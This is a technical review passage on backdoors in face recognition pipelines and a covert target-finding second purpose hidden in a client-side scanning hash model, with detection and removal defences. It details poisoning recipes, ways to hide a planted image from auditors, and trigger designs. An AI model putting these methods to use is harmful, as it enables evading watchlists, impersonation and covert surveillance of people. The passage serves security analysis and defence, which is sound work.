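The merging tests used pairs of people who look nothing alike. Photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched 98.47% of the time. The other pairs, Rihanna with Jeff Bezos, Barack Obama with Elon Musk, and Anthony Mackie with Margot Robbie, each matched more than 98% of the time.

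Several attackers can also edit the same model without knowing about each other. When Zehavi and colleagues shattered all ten celebrities in one copy, making each edit as if the model were untouched, the success rate for each person was still at least 96.39%. Accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, which means the error rate rose by about three-quarters, from 0.65% to 1.13%. A buyer could notice this by comparing the edited copy with the original model, but without the original the score would look ordinary.

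### At a watchlist, a passport gate and a street camera

A shattered person would not need a false passport or an accomplice to get past an airport camera, because the system would usually fail to match them to their own photograph on the watchlist. It would raise no alert, and its records would look normal, since almost everyone who passes the camera matches nobody on the list.

The protection is good but not complete, because the published rates apply to single pairs of photographs. If the watchlist holds five photographs of the person and each has an independent 2.5% chance of matching, the system has about a 12% chance of catching them on one probe. Someone trying to avoid being tracked between street cameras faces worse odds. Ten sightings make 45 pairs, so about one pair would match on average, and a single match links two sightings. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues,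 2026), a study of making people unrecognisable on purpose, applies this stricter standard, under which a person remains linkable as long as any pair of their images matches.

The pairs that still match may matter less than one would expect from their number. The remaining parts of two embeddings are most likely to match when the photographs share the same pose and lighting, as frames from one camera do. Öztürk and colleagues point out that object-tracking software can link such frames without face recognition.

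At an automated passport gate, shattering would hinder the person it is meant to help, because the gate would reject the traveller's genuine passport and send them to an officer. Merging two people is more useful there, since it lets one travel on the other's genuine passport. Freeman could pass the gate as Johansson, but a human officer would notice the mismatch, so a sensible impostor would choose a partner of roughly the same age and appearance.

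In a camera network, merging two people makes the system attribute one person's sightings to the other. Zehavi and colleagues describe a criminal who appears to have been on a different street at the time of the crime, because a camera there recorded the person they were merged with. That person does not have to cooperate. An attacker could merge a wanted person with a stranger, and the watchlist would then raise alerts for the stranger.

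### How far the FaceNet results carry over

The success of merging depends heavily on the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on each benchmark. The lookalikes in SLLFW require a stricter threshold than the pairs in LFW, and the success rate of merging fell to between 67% and 77% on SLLFW. A border agency is likely to be stricter still, to let very few impostors through. LFW and SLLFW contain only 3,000 different-person pairs each, too few to measure a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, so the success rate of merging at such a strict setting is unknown. A stricter threshold helps shattering, which worked in more than 99% of pairs on SLLFW.

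Testing on celebrities may also have helped the attack. Zehavi and colleagues removed people who appear in the benchmarks from their main tests, but they do not report removing those who appear in FaceNet's training data. They note that such datasets consist largely of celebrity photographs from the web. A model tends to form tight clusters from photographs of people it was trained on, and tight clusters are easier to merge. This could explain why the attack did better on the four mismatched celebrity pairs (98%) than on randomly chosen pairs (95%). The attack might work less well for a smuggler whose face was never in any training set.

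All the tests compared two photographs at a time. None measured where the right person ranks among the nearest candidates, which is what matters when an examiner looks through a list of them. A shattered person's stored photograph should rank no higher than a random stranger's, so in a gallery of a million it would almost never appear in a list of 50. The experiments also do not show how often a shattered person's probe falsely matches someone else. If the remnants mostly reflect pose and lighting, the probe might match strangers photographed in similar conditions.

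Finally, FaceNet is an old design, and Zehavi and colleagues did not test the large-margin extractors that are now standard. The same geometry should apply to them, since they produce even tighter cones. Better evidence comes from researchers who tried to hide people for a lawful reason.

### Forgetting people on request

Data protection law may require a company to forget someone. For most models, researchers take this to mean that the model should behave as if it had never been trained on that person's data. Öztürk and colleagues explain that this achieves little in face recognition, because an open-set model recognises people it was never trained on. A model retrained without someone's photographs can therefore still recognise them. To prevent this, the company has to alter the embedding space specifically to make that person unrecognisable.

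Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, does this with a loss function that rewards the model for scattering a person's photographs. For two photographs of the same person whose embeddings are an angle θ apart, the loss is

$$\ell=\max(0,\;m+\cos\theta)$$

This loss falls as θ grows, so training increases θ instead of reducing it as usual. The loss reaches zero when cos θ is −*m*, where θ is slightly larger than a right angle if *m* is small, so training does not push the photographs apart indefinitely. Zakharov tested the method on a network trained with CosFace, a large-margin loss closely related to ArcFace. Several older methods of making a model forget reduced its ability to name the chosen people but left their clusters largely intact, so a search could still find them. The new loss broke up the clusters, and searches for other people stayed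 competitive.

Öztürk and colleagues went further by fine-tuning the model to map each photograph of the person to its own direction, nearly perpendicular to all the others. They trained on the ordinary task at the same time to preserve accuracy for other people. In tests on three networks, every method that acted directly on the geometry made the chosen people nearly unidentifiable. These people were not in the original training data, which resolves the doubt about celebrities in the FaceNet experiments.

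The strongest of these methods worked whenever at least one of the two photographs in a comparison had been used in the fine-tuning. A dishonest vendor that obtained the custody photograph used on a police watchlist could include it in the fine-tuning, and every later comparison with that watchlist entry would then meet this condition.

Fine-tuning takes more computing power and data than Zehavi and colleagues' edit, but a vendor has both. The vendor may not need identity labels, since *CURE* (2025) proposes a way to erase people from a face recognition model without them.

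Öztürk and colleagues call their work the opposite of a backdoor. They say a backdoor makes a system accept a comparison it should reject, while forgetting makes it reject one it would otherwise accept. They accept that both involve changing a deployed model and that detecting such changes is a shared concern. Shattering does not fit this division, because it is a backdoor with the same effect as forgetting. The difference between lawfully erasing a person and hiding a fugitive is whether the system's user knows about the change and agreed to it. A vendor that routinely fulfils erasure requests would also have an innocent explanation if a customer noticed that one person never matched.

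### A phone scanner with a second purpose

Shattering and merging interfere with searches the user intends to run. A supplier could also build in a search the user doesn't know about, as Jain and colleagues showed with a model whose official purpose is unrelated to faces.

Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, which also prevents the companies from checking for images of child sexual abuse. Client-side scanning checks each picture on the phone, before encryption. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), Apple announced in August 2021 a system to scan pictures uploaded to iCloud, and Britain's online safety legislation of 2023 contains a provision for scanning encrypted messages.

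A scanner of this kind uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers called a perceptual hash, which stays almost the same if someone crops, recolours or compresses the picture. The phone compares each hash with a database of hashes of known illegal pictures and reports the picture if its hash is close enough to one of them, so the illegal pictures themselves do not need to be stored on the phone. The network works much like a feature extractor, except that it groups edited copies of one picture instead of photographs of one person.

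Critics had already warned that a government could add other material to the database. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), an analysis of how privacy technologies can be turned against their users, makes this point about scanning in general. An unaltered copy detector limits the damage, because a photograph of a dissident in the database would match only copies of that photograph. Jain and colleagues removed this limit by changing the model. Their attacker supplies the hashing network, perhaps under a government mandate, and wants to find new pictures of one target person on everybody's phones.

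### Training for both jobs at once

Jain and colleagues started from the training method of the model that won a Facebook copy detection competition. The method uses a contrastive loss, which depends on the distance *d* between the hashes of two images. If the images have the same label, the loss is *d*, so training pulls their hashes together. If the labels differ, the loss is 1 − *d* while *d* is below 1, so training pushes the hashes apart. The model's second purpose comes from the choice of labels.

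| Two images showing | Labels | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies of one ordinary picture | Same | To match them |
| The target person, in two different photographs | Same | To match them |
| Any other person, in two different photographs | Different | To keep them apart |

The last row keeps the model from becoming a general face recogniser, which would be much easier to discover. Jain and colleagues used 100 photographs of the target, along with photographs of 1,000 other people. The full training objective is a weighted sum of the loss on ordinary pictures and the loss on faces:

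$$L=0.97\,L_{\text{copies}}+0.03\,L_{\text{faces}}$$

Each batch contained 96 ordinary pictures and 12 photographs of faces. Each of the 12 had a 2.5% chance of showing the target, so the target appeared in about one batch in four. Training took about 30 hours on two graphics processors.

### One extra picture in the database

The trained model gives the target's photographs similar hashes, but the scanner reports a picture only if its hash is close to one in the database. If an attacker added 100 photographs of the target to the database, an auditor who looked would notice them immediately. Jain and colleagues avoided detection in three steps.

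1. They averaged the hashes of the 100 training photographs. The photographs cluster so tightly that this one average finds the target almost as well as all 100 hashes do.
2. They took a picture of the kind that belongs in the database. In the experiment, photographs of dogs stood in for illegal images.
3. They made small changes to its pixels until its hash equalled the average.

The altered pictures look almost the same as the originals, with a median score of 0.98 on a standard measure of visual similarity that runs from 0 to 1. An auditor who examined one would see an illegal image that belongs in the database. Once it is added, phones start reporting photographs of the target.

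### How often the scanner finds the target

Jain and colleagues trained ten models, each with a different target person, and ten honest models for comparison. The figures are medians.

| | Honest model | Model with the second purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of known pictures found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Flagged copies that were real copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photographs of the target found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
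| False alarms for the target, per million photographs of other people | 5.7 | 82.7 |

The 67% rate varied between targets, with an interquartile range of 18 percentage points. It fell to 54% with 50 training photographs and to 35% with 25. A single model trained to find all ten people found 51% of their photographs. Shortening the hash to a string of ones and zeros, as real scanners often do, made almost no difference, and neither did a stricter threshold.

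Because the target is so rare, even a rate of about 83 false alarms per million means that most flagged photographs would show other people. If ten of a million photographs of faces show the target, the scanner would find about seven of them and flag about 83 photographs of other people. This would be a serious problem for an ordinary police search, but it is less serious here because Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker receives the flagged pictures unencrypted and so could run a proper face recognition model on them.

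The extra false alarms would also be hard to notice among the scanner's ordinary ones. With a database of a million pictures, models without the second purpose wrongly flagged about 2,873 of every million everyday images, and models with it flagged about 2,774. Adding the target's photographs to the database raised the second figure by only 0.3 per million. About 17% of those everyday images contained faces, so the increase would be greater in a messaging app full of portraits. Even if every picture showed a face, 83 more false alarms per million would add about 3%, much less than the variation between models.

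### Does the second purpose show?

Jain and colleagues checked for two signs that might make an auditor suspicious. The first was a reaction to faces in general, which the models did not show. The models found 0.5% of new photographs of people other than the target, fewer than the 1.1% that honest models found. The second was unusual activity inside the network. In their plots, the average activity of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer looked similar for faces of other people and for ordinary pictures.

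This is modest evidence of concealment. Jain and colleagues compared the patterns by eye, in one layer of one model, and did not try any existing methods for detecting backdoors. The pattern did change for photographs of the target. They acknowledge that an auditor who had photographs of the target and thought to try them would easily find the second purpose.

The attacker also has to supply the model, influence the threshold, add to the database and receive the flagged pictures. A state agency that runs the whole scheme could do all this, but an outsider could not. A government could make the attack harder by requiring an older type of hash that follows fixed rules rather than being trained. Jain and colleagues think that hiding a second purpose in such a hash would be difficult but not impossible, and that the older hashes would produce many more false alarms.

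The copy detector itself was mediocre and missed half of the copies. Jain and colleagues had shortened the training to save computing power, and they regard their results as a lower limit on what a better-funded attacker could achieve. This is plausible for the detection rate, since they lacked the computing power to search for the best settings. It is less certain that the second purpose would stay as well hidden in a model trained to find the target more often.

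Unlike a phone scanner's model, the model in a police force's face recognition system can already recognise anybody, so a vendor who wanted a secret search would not have to teach it a new face. The vendor would only need an entry in the gallery, but the police control the gallery. The vendor could get round this by merging the target with someone already on the watchlist. The system would then raise an alert under that other person's name whenever the target passed a camera, and a vendor with access to the alerts could pick out those triggered by the target. Neither Zehavi and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues tested such a combination, and it would fail as soon as the police removed the other person from the watchlist.

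## Backdoors in face detectors and spoof checks, and whether they survive the whole system

Most of the success rates so far come from tests of a single network, often on photographs already cropped and aligned. In a working system, a face must pass through detection, alignment and often a spoof check before it reaches the feature extractor. Le Roux and colleagues measured how much of a backdoor's effect remains after these steps. They also planted backdoors in the detector and the spoof check, and found that either can be a better target than the extractor.

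### How earlier stages weaken a trigger

The detector may miss a face if the trigger hides too much of it. Alignment shrinks, rotates and crops the picture, so the trigger reaches the next network at a different size and angle than it had in training. The spoof check looks for signs of paper or a screen and may reject a real face because the trigger looks artificial.

*Trembling triggers*, which studies how face recognition backdoors respond to inexact triggers, points out that earlier experiments used identical triggers in training and in the attack. The practical risk depends on whether an approximate trigger also works. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* criticises earlier backdoor research for concentrating on digital tests and neglecting physical ones.

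A backdoor can work less often in a complete system than in the extractor alone. Le Roux and colleagues used false labels to plant a backdoor in an extractor called IR-SE-50, with stripes over the whole face as the trigger. When they tested the extractor alone, two different people with stripes matched 100% of the time. In complete systems, the match rate fell to between 48% and 52%, even counting only faces that had passed the earlier stages.

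Another extractor had the opposite problem. Once part of a system, it matched at least 98% of pairs of different people, with or without a trigger. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that alignment set off the backdoor by adding grey padding at the edges of pictures. This was the network that did well on the LFW benchmark but failed on IJB-B, so failed training may be a simpler explanation. Either way, a buyer who tested it only on LFW would have accepted a useless extractor.

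### Inventing a face or rotating its landmarks

A face detector learns from images labelled with the bounding box and landmarks of each face. Le Roux and colleagues altered both images and labels in WIDER-Face, a dataset of 32,203 images, to plant two kinds of backdoor.

In the face generation attack, the attacker pastes a 64 by 64 pixel square at a random place in a training picture. The square contains either stripes or noise with a blue border. The attacker labels the square as a face, with five evenly spaced landmarks. The trained detector then reports a face wherever the square appears.

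In the landmark shift attack, the attacker puts a small blue square on a real face, or stripes over all of it, and rotates the landmarks in the label by 30 degrees. The trained detector still detects a face that has the trigger, but misplaces its eyes, nose and mouth, so alignment skews the image. The published formula uses an angle of 0.3, which would be about 17 degrees if it is in radians, so the actual rotation may have been less than 30 degrees.

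The poison rate was 10% for the squares and 5% for the stripes. The fainter squares had an opacity of 50% and the stronger ones 100%, while the stripes had opacities of 16% and 30%. The table gives the range of success rates for two detector networks.

| Attack | Trigger | Fainter trigger | Stronger trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented face | Noise square | 97.3–99.3% | 98.2–99.0% |
| Invented face | Stripes | 76.6–87.7% | 92.8–96.7% |
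| Rotated landmarks | Blue square | 99.2–99.3% | 99.3–99.6% |
| Rotated landmarks | Stripes | 0.6–87.3% | 92.4–97.5% |

The test for rotated landmarks was lenient because it counted a success whenever the detector's landmarks were closer to the rotated positions than to the true ones. On ordinary pictures, the backdoored detectors scored between 97.9% and 98.7%, about the same as clean detectors.

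Both attacks can cause false matches even though the extractor is clean. In the invented-face attack, the extractor receives a picture of the trigger instead of the attacker's face, and two pictures of the same trigger match because they look alike. In the rotated-landmark attack, the extractor receives skewed faces unlike any in its training data, and it often gives different people similar embeddings.

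An accomplice first has to enrol with the trigger, as in an all-to-one attack on an extractor. If the backdoored detector detects a face where there is none, the enrolment photograph would be a square of noise or stripes, which any official looking at it would notice. A system that processes only the largest face in view might also ignore a small square beside a real person.

### Passing a photograph off as a live face

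A spoof check has only two outputs, live or fake, so the attacker can use ordinary poison-label poisoning. Le Roux and colleagues added triggers to pictures of printed or replayed faces and changed their labels from fake to live. They trained two networks, AENet and MobileNetV2, on about 625,000 pictures with a poison rate of 10%. When tested alone, the backdoored checks accepted at least 99.9% of fake faces with the trigger.

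In complete systems, the results depended on the trigger. The table gives averages.

| Trigger | Fakes accepted without the trigger | Fakes accepted with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes over the whole face | 12.4% | 94.1% |
| Glasses | 26.7% | 77.4% |
| Small noise square | 16.3% | 57.2% |
| Computed patch | 12.4% | 14.5% |

The attacker computes the last trigger so that it strongly activates one chosen unit in the network. Le Roux and colleagues suppose that alignment destroys this trigger's fine pattern. The glasses, taken from the 2017 poisoning experiments of Chen and colleagues, are large and simple, and much of their effect survives. On MobileNetV2, however, the glasses backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.6% to 84.3%, which a buyer might notice.

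The obvious way to exploit a backdoored spoof check is to hold up a photograph of the victim with the trigger on it. The spoof check accepts the photograph as live, and a clean extractor correctly recognises the victim. The attacker needs no accomplice and can choose the victim at any time. Le Roux and colleagues did not test this attack, because their system tests count only matches between different people. The trigger glasses might hide enough of the victim's face to prevent a match. The small noise square would hide much less, and it more than tripled the share of fakes that passed.

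Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, planted a backdoor in spoof checks while leaving every label correct. The attacker wants one particular fake, such as a face shown on a phone screen, to pass the check.

1. The attacker chooses a picture of that fake as the trigger.
2. A neural network, designed to disguise people's identities, hides features of the trigger picture in photographs of live faces. The photographs look almost unchanged, but their embeddings move towards that of the trigger picture.
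3. The attacker swaps these photographs for some of the originals in the training set. Their label, live, is still correct.
4. The spoof check learns to associate the hidden features with live faces, and so accepts the fake.

The experiments used the video collections SiW (4,778 videos of 165 people) and OULU-NPU (4,950 videos of 55 people). The trigger picture always came from the collection not used for training. The error rate in the table is the average of the share of live faces rejected and the share of fakes accepted for the type of fake that fooled the check most often.

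| Spoof check and data | Photographs replaced | Error before | Error after | Trigger accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN on SiW, trained on printed fakes and tested on screens | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| PatchNet on SiW, with changes of pose and expression | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| PatchNet on OULU-NPU, with unfamiliar cameras | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

In Iwamatsu and colleagues' results, the attack on STDN raised the error rate by half, although they write that it was almost unchanged. The PatchNet attack on SiW is better evidence that the backdoor can stay hidden. All three attacks replaced at least half of the photographs, presumably half of the live ones, since the attack alters no others. That is far more than a casual contributor could supply. Someone with that much control over the data could instead change labels, as Le Roux and colleagues did with a 10% poison rate,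 although a reviewer would spot false labels more easily.

The trigger test was also limited to whether the spoof check accepted the chosen trigger picture. An attacker at a real camera would produce a new picture of the screen, with different light and reflections.

### The survival rate

Le Roux and colleagues combine the stages of a system in one figure, the survival rate:

$$\text{survival rate}=D\times A\times M$$

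*D* is the detection rate for faces with the trigger, *A* is the share of those faces that the spoof check accepts, and *M* is the false match rate between different people who both show the trigger. *D* is measured by average precision, a standard score that falls when a detector misses faces or reports faces that are not there.

With the noise square as an invented face, the backdoored detector found 99.9% of the squares. The spoof check accepted 20.4% of these, and 95.3% of the resulting pairs matched:

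$$0.999\times0.204\times0.953=0.194$$

The survival rate is therefore 19.4%, although the detector and the extractor did almost exactly what the attacker wanted. With stripes, a diffuse pattern that fills the invented face, the spoof check accepted 76.7%:

$$0.989\times0.767\times0.986=0.748$$

The detection and match rates are nearly the same in both cases, so the spoof check accounts for almost all of the difference between 19.4% and 74.8%.

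The formula includes detection and the spoof check only once, so it applies to an attacker who arrives after the accomplice has enrolled. If the accomplice also had to pass these automatic checks in a single attempt, the chance of both succeeding would be about 4% with the noise square and 57% with the stripes. In practice, someone enrolling can usually try again with another photograph.

### Twenty complete systems

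Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two spoof checks and five extractors into 20 systems, and put a backdoor in one network at a time. They tested the systems on pictures of 256 people, which gave more than 250,000 pairs of pictures showing different people. The table shows the averages for selected attacks.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
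|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, invented face | Noise square | 99.9% | 20.4% | 95.3% | 19.4% |
| Detector, invented face | Stripes | 98.9% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 74.8% |
| Detector, rotated landmarks | Blue square | 99.5% | 17.7% | 50.5% | 8.9% |
| Detector, rotated landmarks | Stripes | 97.1% | 49.4% | 76.1% | 36.5% |
| Spoof check | Glasses | 97.5% | 77.4% | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Spoof check | Stripes | 96.3% | 94.1% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
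| Extractor, false labels | Noise square | 99.2% | 20.3% | 97.6% | 19.7% |
| Extractor, false labels | Stripes | 96.3% | 76.1% | 87.4% | 64.1% |
| None | Adversarial mask | 97.9% | 25.9% | 95.9% | 24.3% |

A backdoor in the extractor does not help a face pass the spoof check. The clean spoof checks accepted 90% of ordinary live faces but only 20% of live faces with a noise square. The most successful attack was a detector backdoor triggered by stripes in 16 of the 20 systems, and a spoof-check backdoor with the same kind of trigger in the other four.

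The last row of the table is the attack from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, in which an insider enrols while wearing an adversarial pattern, without tampering with any network. In all 20 systems, this attack survived more often than the noise-square backdoor in the extractor.

With rotated landmarks and stripes, the survival rate depended heavily on the spoof check. It was 82% to 94% in the ten systems with AENet and at most 1.6% in the ten with MobileNetV2. No system was close to the published average of 36.5%. That figure is also lower than the mean over the 20 systems, about 45.5%, because Le Roux and colleagues averaged each stage separately and then multiplied the averages. The invented face with stripes was more consistent, with a survival rate of 68% to 84% in every system.

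The choice of extractor matters most when the attack relies on a trigger that confuses a clean extractor. With the glasses backdoor in the spoof check, the survival rate was 15% to 22% in systems with IR-SE-50 and 52% to 68% in systems with RobFaceNet. Without any trigger, IR-SE-50 falsely matched less than 1% of pairs of different people, while RobFaceNet falsely matched about 14%. The average false match rate over all the systems was 5%, which is far too high for a border gate. A stricter match threshold would probably weaken the glasses attack considerably. It might have less effect on the attack that rotates landmarks with a stripe trigger, since 97% of those pairs matched even on IR-SE-50 when AENet was the spoof check.

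The highest survival rates all depend on stripes that cover a whole face, real or invented. Le Roux and colleagues consider such diffuse patterns hard to produce in real life. Li and colleagues' flickering lamp can put stripes on a real face, but only at close range.

The spoof checks were ordinary, publicly available networks, and Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced ones may behave differently. They also tried adding a quality check to one system with backdoored extractors. The noise square's survival rate was 51.3% with the quality check and 19.8% without it, because the spoof check's acceptance rate for the remaining faces rose from 20.5% to 59.4%. The quality check removed only about a tenth of the faces, which could have raised that acceptance rate to 22.7% at most. Something else in the set-up must have differed to cause most of the increase, so the test provides little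 evidence about quality checks.

### A sticky note in front of a webcam

Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note, which anyone could carry, as a trigger. They photographed a note 20 times, in different light and at different angles, and added the cut-out images to training photographs, randomly varying their size, angle and brightness. This planted an all-to-one backdoor in the extractor MobileFaceNet. They combined the backdoored extractor with a clean detector and AENet, and used an ordinary webcam.

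Ten people held up the note in nine sessions over two days, which gave just over 50 pairs of different people. The survival rate was up to 70% but dropped to about 20% when the two pictures came from different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

The 20% figure is more relevant to most attacks, because the accomplice would normally enrol days or months before the attacker arrives. An attacker who could try several times would have a better than 20% chance of succeeding, but might attract attention. Both figures are uncertain because all the pairs came from only ten people. The trial also had no reported comparison with a clean extractor, so it is unclear how many of the matches the backdoor caused.

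The trigger was easy to disable. It stopped working when a hand covered two or more sides of the note, when someone drew a large circle on the note or crossed it out, or when squeezing the paper made the light on it uneven. It still worked with small dots or red writing on the note. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the result for red writing to one of the 20 training photographs, which showed a note with "test" written on it. An attacker could presumably make the trigger more robust by including more such variations in training.

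The detector backdoors were tested only briefly in the physical world. A printed square reliably made the detector detect a face. The attack that rotates landmarks worked less well, because the detector kept switching between the correct and rotated positions.

### When one vendor supplies every network

Le Roux and colleagues put only one backdoor in each system because a system's networks might come from different specialised suppliers, and an attacker would have to compromise several suppliers to plant more. A vendor that delivers a complete system would not have this problem and could train the spoof check and the extractor to respond to the same trigger.

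The noise-square backdoor in the extractor survived 19.7% of the time because a clean spoof check accepted only 20.3% of the faces. The backdoored spoof check accepted 57.2% of fake faces with a similar square. If it accepted live faces at the same rate, combining the two backdoors would raise the survival rate to roughly 55% (0.992 × 0.572 × 0.976). Nobody has tested this combination, and training both networks on realigned triggers might raise the rate further.

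Someone avoiding a watchlist needs only one stage of the system to fail, whereas an impostor has to get through every stage. Le Roux and colleagues did not test evasion, although they note that backdoors in general object detectors can make objects disappear. If a backdoor could make a face detector miss faces with a chosen trigger, the system would never compute an embedding for the person wearing it, and a clean extractor would be no protection.

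## Finding and removing a backdoor

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training images, the finished weights, or the model's responses during use. A vendor has access to all three, but its customer may have only a program that takes in images and returns embeddings or scores, which rules out most published methods. Unnervik and colleagues compared ten earlier methods and found that eight need access to the inside of the model. They found no evaluation of any of the ten on an open-set model.

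| Method | What the defender needs | What gives the backdoor away |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training images and weights | Two separate groups of photographs under one name |
| Spectral signatures | Training images and weights | Outliers among the photographs under one name |
| Early identity pruning | Control of the training | A name the model learns unusually fast |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and some clean images | A small pattern that makes everyone look like one person |
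| Accessory search (Raj and colleagues) | Weights, clean images and pictures of accessories | A hat or pair of glasses with the same effect |
| Pruning | Weights and some clean images | Units that stay quiet on ordinary faces |
| Rank check | Weights of the last layer | A missing dimension |
| STRIP | Inputs, outputs and some clean images | A name that survives blending with other faces |
| TrueBiometric | Input images, and much more for its repair step | Something odd in the picture |
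| Model pairing | Inputs, embeddings, unlabelled faces and a second model | Disagreement between the models |

### Sorting the training images

Activation clustering relies on the target's folder containing two kinds of photograph. The network recognises the target's own photographs by the face and the poisoned ones by the trigger, so the two kinds should activate different units in its last hidden layer. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records these activations for every photograph under one name, and uses a standard algorithm to split them into two groups. A small group clearly separate from the rest suggests poison. The defender deletes or relabels the photographs in that group and retrains the model.

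The spectral signatures method gives each photograph in a folder an outlier score:

$$s_i=\bigl((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

Here *hᵢ* is the list of activations for photograph *i*, *h̄* is the average over the folder, and *v* is the direction in which the folder's photographs differ most. Suppose 10 of 100 photographs are poisoned, and that along *v* the clean ones lie at 0 and the poisoned ones at 10. The average is 1, so each clean photograph scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and each poisoned one scores (10 − 1)² = 81. The defender deletes the highest-scoring photographs and retrains the model.

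Wenger and colleagues tested both methods on their models with physical triggers, except the earrings, which had failed as a trigger. Activation clustering found between 41% and 54% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the object. Its false positive rate was 58% to 74%, so it flagged clean photographs at least as readily. Spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs. When the researchers deleted the photographs this method had flagged and trained a new model from scratch, the attack's success rate fell by less than 2%, evidently because more than half of the poisoned photographs were still in the data.

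Wenger and colleagues attribute these failures to the use of real objects as triggers. The photographs used to train a face recognition network already include sunglasses and scarves, so the network processes them largely with the units it uses for ordinary photographs. Activations for clean and poisoned images correlated at 0.33 to 0.86. An artificial pattern such as a block of random pixels is easier to separate because nothing like it occurs in ordinary photographs.

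The experiment's design may also have put both methods at a disadvantage, because three-quarters of the target's folder was poisoned (around 140 photographs, alongside about 43 clean ones). If 77 of the 100 photographs in the example above were poisoned, the average would be 7.7. The clean photographs would then score 59 and the poisoned ones 5, so the defender would delete the clean ones. A fairer test would poison about a tenth of the folder, as in the sunglasses attack by Chen and colleagues.

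In Le Roux and colleagues' all-to-one attack, the poisoned photographs under the target's name outnumber the genuine ones by more than 40 to 1, so a search for outliers would fail there too.

### Dropping what the model learns fastest

Because a trigger varies less than a face, networks often learn it first. Early identity pruning therefore drops the identities that the model learns fastest, and the trainer finishes training on the rest. Face datasets contain so many people that losing a few does little harm. Dropping the fastest-learned 1% of the 85,742 people in the dataset used by Le Roux and colleagues would remove 857 of them, and the trainer would not need to know which were poisoned.

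The method depends on the trigger being easy to learn. The small square in the Idiap experiments was not easy to learn, and the images poisoned with it shared a folder with the victim's ordinary photographs. The victim's identity would probably not be among those the model learns fastest, so the backdoor would survive.

*DiffPhysBA* (2024) also suggests caution, though it studied a related task, person re-identification, in which models match people between cameras by their whole appearance. It planted backdoors in these models, then tested a defence that trains one model to pick up the backdoor early and a second to avoid whatever the first has learned. With physical triggers, the attack's success rate fell only from 94.4% to 86.5% on one dataset and from 83.2% to 80.1% on another, where accuracy on clean images also fell from 71% to 66%.

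### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who has the weights but not the training data can try to work out the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse does this for closed-set models. For each person *t* the model can name, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that name to everybody. Using the blending formula from the poisoning attacks, in which *p* is a pattern and *m* its opacity at each pixel, the search solves

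$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_i \ell\bigl(f((1-m)\,x_i+m\,p),\ t\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is low when the pattern makes the model *f* identify all the clean images *xᵢ* as *t*. The second adds λ for each pixel the pattern covers. In a clean model, making *f* identify everyone as *t* takes a fairly large pattern, whoever *t* is. In a backdoored model, the trigger already has this effect for the target, so the target's pattern should be much smaller. Neural Cleanse takes the distance between each pattern's size and the median, divides it by the usual spread, and treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. If the median pattern covers 100 pixels, the spread is 15, and one person's pattern covers only 40, that person's score is 4.

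Wenger and colleagues ran the method on ten models for each object, one for each choice of target. It detected six of the ten backdoors triggered by coloured dots, three of those triggered by white tape and one triggered by sunglasses. It detected none triggered by a bandana or either tattoo. A search for small patterns is likely to miss a bandana, which covers much of the face. But the method also missed the tattoos, which were small, so size can't be the whole explanation.

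Neural Cleanse cannot run unmodified on an open-set extractor, because it tests class labels, which such an extractor does not output. A defender could instead search for a pattern that makes different people's faces match. But Le Roux and colleagues' adversarial mask had this effect on clean extractors, so finding such a pattern would be weak evidence of a backdoor unless the pattern were unusually small.

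The trigger in a one-to-one backdoor works for only one impostor. Unnervik and colleagues point out that a search would therefore have to cover pairs of impostor and victim. For 85,742 people, there are more than 7 billion such pairs.

### Searching a wardrobe of accessories

A reconstructed pattern usually looks like coloured noise, so a guard at a gate can't learn from it what to watch for. Raj and colleagues therefore look for a real object that has the same effect. They start with a reconstruction similar to Neural Cleanse, but add a penalty for ragged edges so that the pattern forms solid shapes. They then take pictures of hats, masks, bow ties, sunglasses and false moustaches. For each object, a program finds the size and position that best fit the pattern, pastes the object onto clean faces and records how often the model gives the target's name.

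The researchers tested this on 50 closed-set networks, each backdoored with a different accessory. Their collection never contained the identical accessory, only similar objects, such as another model of red sunglasses. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the correct type and colour of object was still among the top five guesses 68% of the time, compared with 38% for trying every object in many positions. When the trigger was a combination, such as a red hat worn with a blue bow tie, the top five included the right answer only 20% of the time. The objects found in those cases still fooled the network 89% of the time on average, so they would at least have revealed that something was wrong.

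These tests assume that the network has a backdoor and look for its trigger. The method did much worse at deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all. Raj and colleagues report a 94% detection rate and a 50% false positive rate on 10 clean and 10 backdoored networks. The 94% cannot be a count out of ten, so it may be an average over several runs. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms reveal accidental backdoors, meaning objects that happen to fool a network nobody tampered with. A user might want to know about these weaknesses too, but could not treat an alarm as evidence against the vendor.

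### Switching off the units that carry the backdoor

Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without identifying the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the units in a late layer by their average activity, and switches them off one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to fall. Units that respond only to the trigger barely activate on clean images, so pruning should remove them before the units that ordinary recognition needs.

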